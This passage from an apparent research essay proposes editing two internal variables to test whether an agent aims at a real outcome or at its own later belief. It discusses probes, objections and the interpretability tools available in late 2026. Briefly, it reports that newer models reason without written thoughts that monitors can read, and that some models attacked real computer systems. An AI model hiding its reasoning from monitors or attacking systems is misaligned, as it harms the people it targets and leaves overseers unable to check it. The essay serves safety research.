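The translations can also be false. They sometimes mention details that aren't in the text the model was reading, and false statements about the model's thinking are harder to catch than these. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. The training creates a more specific problem for D and C, because it rewards translations that allow a good reconstruction. When the agent expects both to have the diamond and to believe that it has it, "I'll have the diamond" may allow an equally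 good reconstruction of either thought, so the four kinds of plan are needed here too.

### An agent that doesn't model itself

The first of three objections to the experiment is that the second variable, C, may not exist. An agent that never predicts its own beliefs has no C for the experimenter to edit.

If an agent plans but has no representation C of its own later beliefs, that absence answers the question, because planning toward a belief requires predicting it. But a weak probe could also fail to find C when it is present. To test the probe, the experimenter could train a copy of the agent to predict its own later beliefs and check that the same method finds C there. Even if C is absent now, an agent that keeps learning could acquire a self-model later, and its present mechanism doesn't settle which variable its choices would then depend on.

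### A policy without an evaluator

The second objection is that many networks have no separate evaluator. In the Sokoban network, the plan and its score are the same activations, and the Craftax agent may have little more than a collection of reflexes.

The experiment doesn't need a separate evaluator, because it tests only whether changing D or C changes what the agent does. Bush and colleagues redirected the Sokoban agent without finding any part that scores plans. If an agent has only reflexes, and predicts neither the diamond nor its own beliefs, neither edit is possible, and we could fairly conclude that neither reading describes it.

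Networks that predict outcomes but spread each prediction over many layers are harder to test. With GPT-OSS-20B, editing one layer at a time never changed the model's move. An experimenter who has to overwrite every layer to change D is unlikely to leave C unchanged. The timing of the edit also matters. Arghal and colleagues found that before the model wrote out its reasoning, its activations encoded the rough layout of the grid and a plan several moves long, while afterwards they mostly encoded the next move. An edit after the reasoning may come too late to affect how the model compares its plans, and an edit before it may have no effect if the model restates the original prediction in writing. The experimenter would probably have to edit the written reasoning too.

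### Does the experiment assume its answer?

The third, more philosophical objection is that the experimenter already has to know what each variable is about, which is what the experiment was supposed to establish. Without that knowledge, the experimenter couldn't label one variable "the diamond will be there" and another "I will believe the diamond is there".

Rajcic and Søgaard make this point more generally, saying that probes for goals depend on an account of what internal states mean. One of their examples is a study by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers to distinguish networks trained with sparse rewards from those trained with frequent ones, and took sparse rewards to be a sign of goal-directedness. Whatever these classifiers learn, their link to goals comes from the researchers' choice of labels.

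The best reply is that the experiment only needs to distinguish the two variables, which it can do without using the word "about". One variable is high for a real diamond that the agent will think it failed to get and low for an imaginary one, and the other does the reverse. The experimenter can check both patterns from the trials. Philosophers who disagree about whether a frog represents flies or food could still agree on which variable is which, and on which one changes the agent's choice.

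This reply makes the labels only as precise as the set of trials. A variable for "there will be something that glitters like a diamond" would behave exactly like D in all four kinds of plan, and so would one for "the experimenter will record a success" if the experimenter always records the truth. To test whether an agent cares about its future evaluator's score rather than its future beliefs, the experimenter needs a third variable and separate trials. Méloux and colleagues advise testing a finding against explicit alternatives, which here means finding a situation in which each alternative the experimenter thinks of differs from D. The experiment can therefore show that an agent isn't aiming at its own later confidence without showing exactly what in the world it is aiming at.

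### The tools available at the end of 2026

Ideally, we would answer the question by tracing every step by which a network turns its predictions into a choice, but that now looks a long way off for large models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had largely moved away from its long-term aim of breaking networks down into understandable parts and explaining how the parts work together. The team now prioritizes work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

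Part of Lindsey's reason is that models have become better at thinking without writing their thoughts down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic has also investigated incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems, and these investigations often depend on what the model was thinking when it acted.

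The change doesn't undermine the two-variable experiment, which needs only two readable variables, not a complete explanation of the network. Tools for reading such variables are improving. In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved "lens" that shows which concepts a model represents partway through its computation. It finds the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. Lindsey says that methods for translating activations into text already support the monitors Anthropic runs on its models, but aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

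Changing one variable while holding a closely related one fixed is harder than reading either, and none of these announcements promises a tool for it. The obvious place to begin is a small agent in a grid with a headset tile. An experimenter could train one copy to get real diamonds even when the headset is available, and another to maximize its own later confidence. If the experimenter couldn't use the two edits to tell those copies apart, there would be no point in trying them on a language model whose goal nobody knows.
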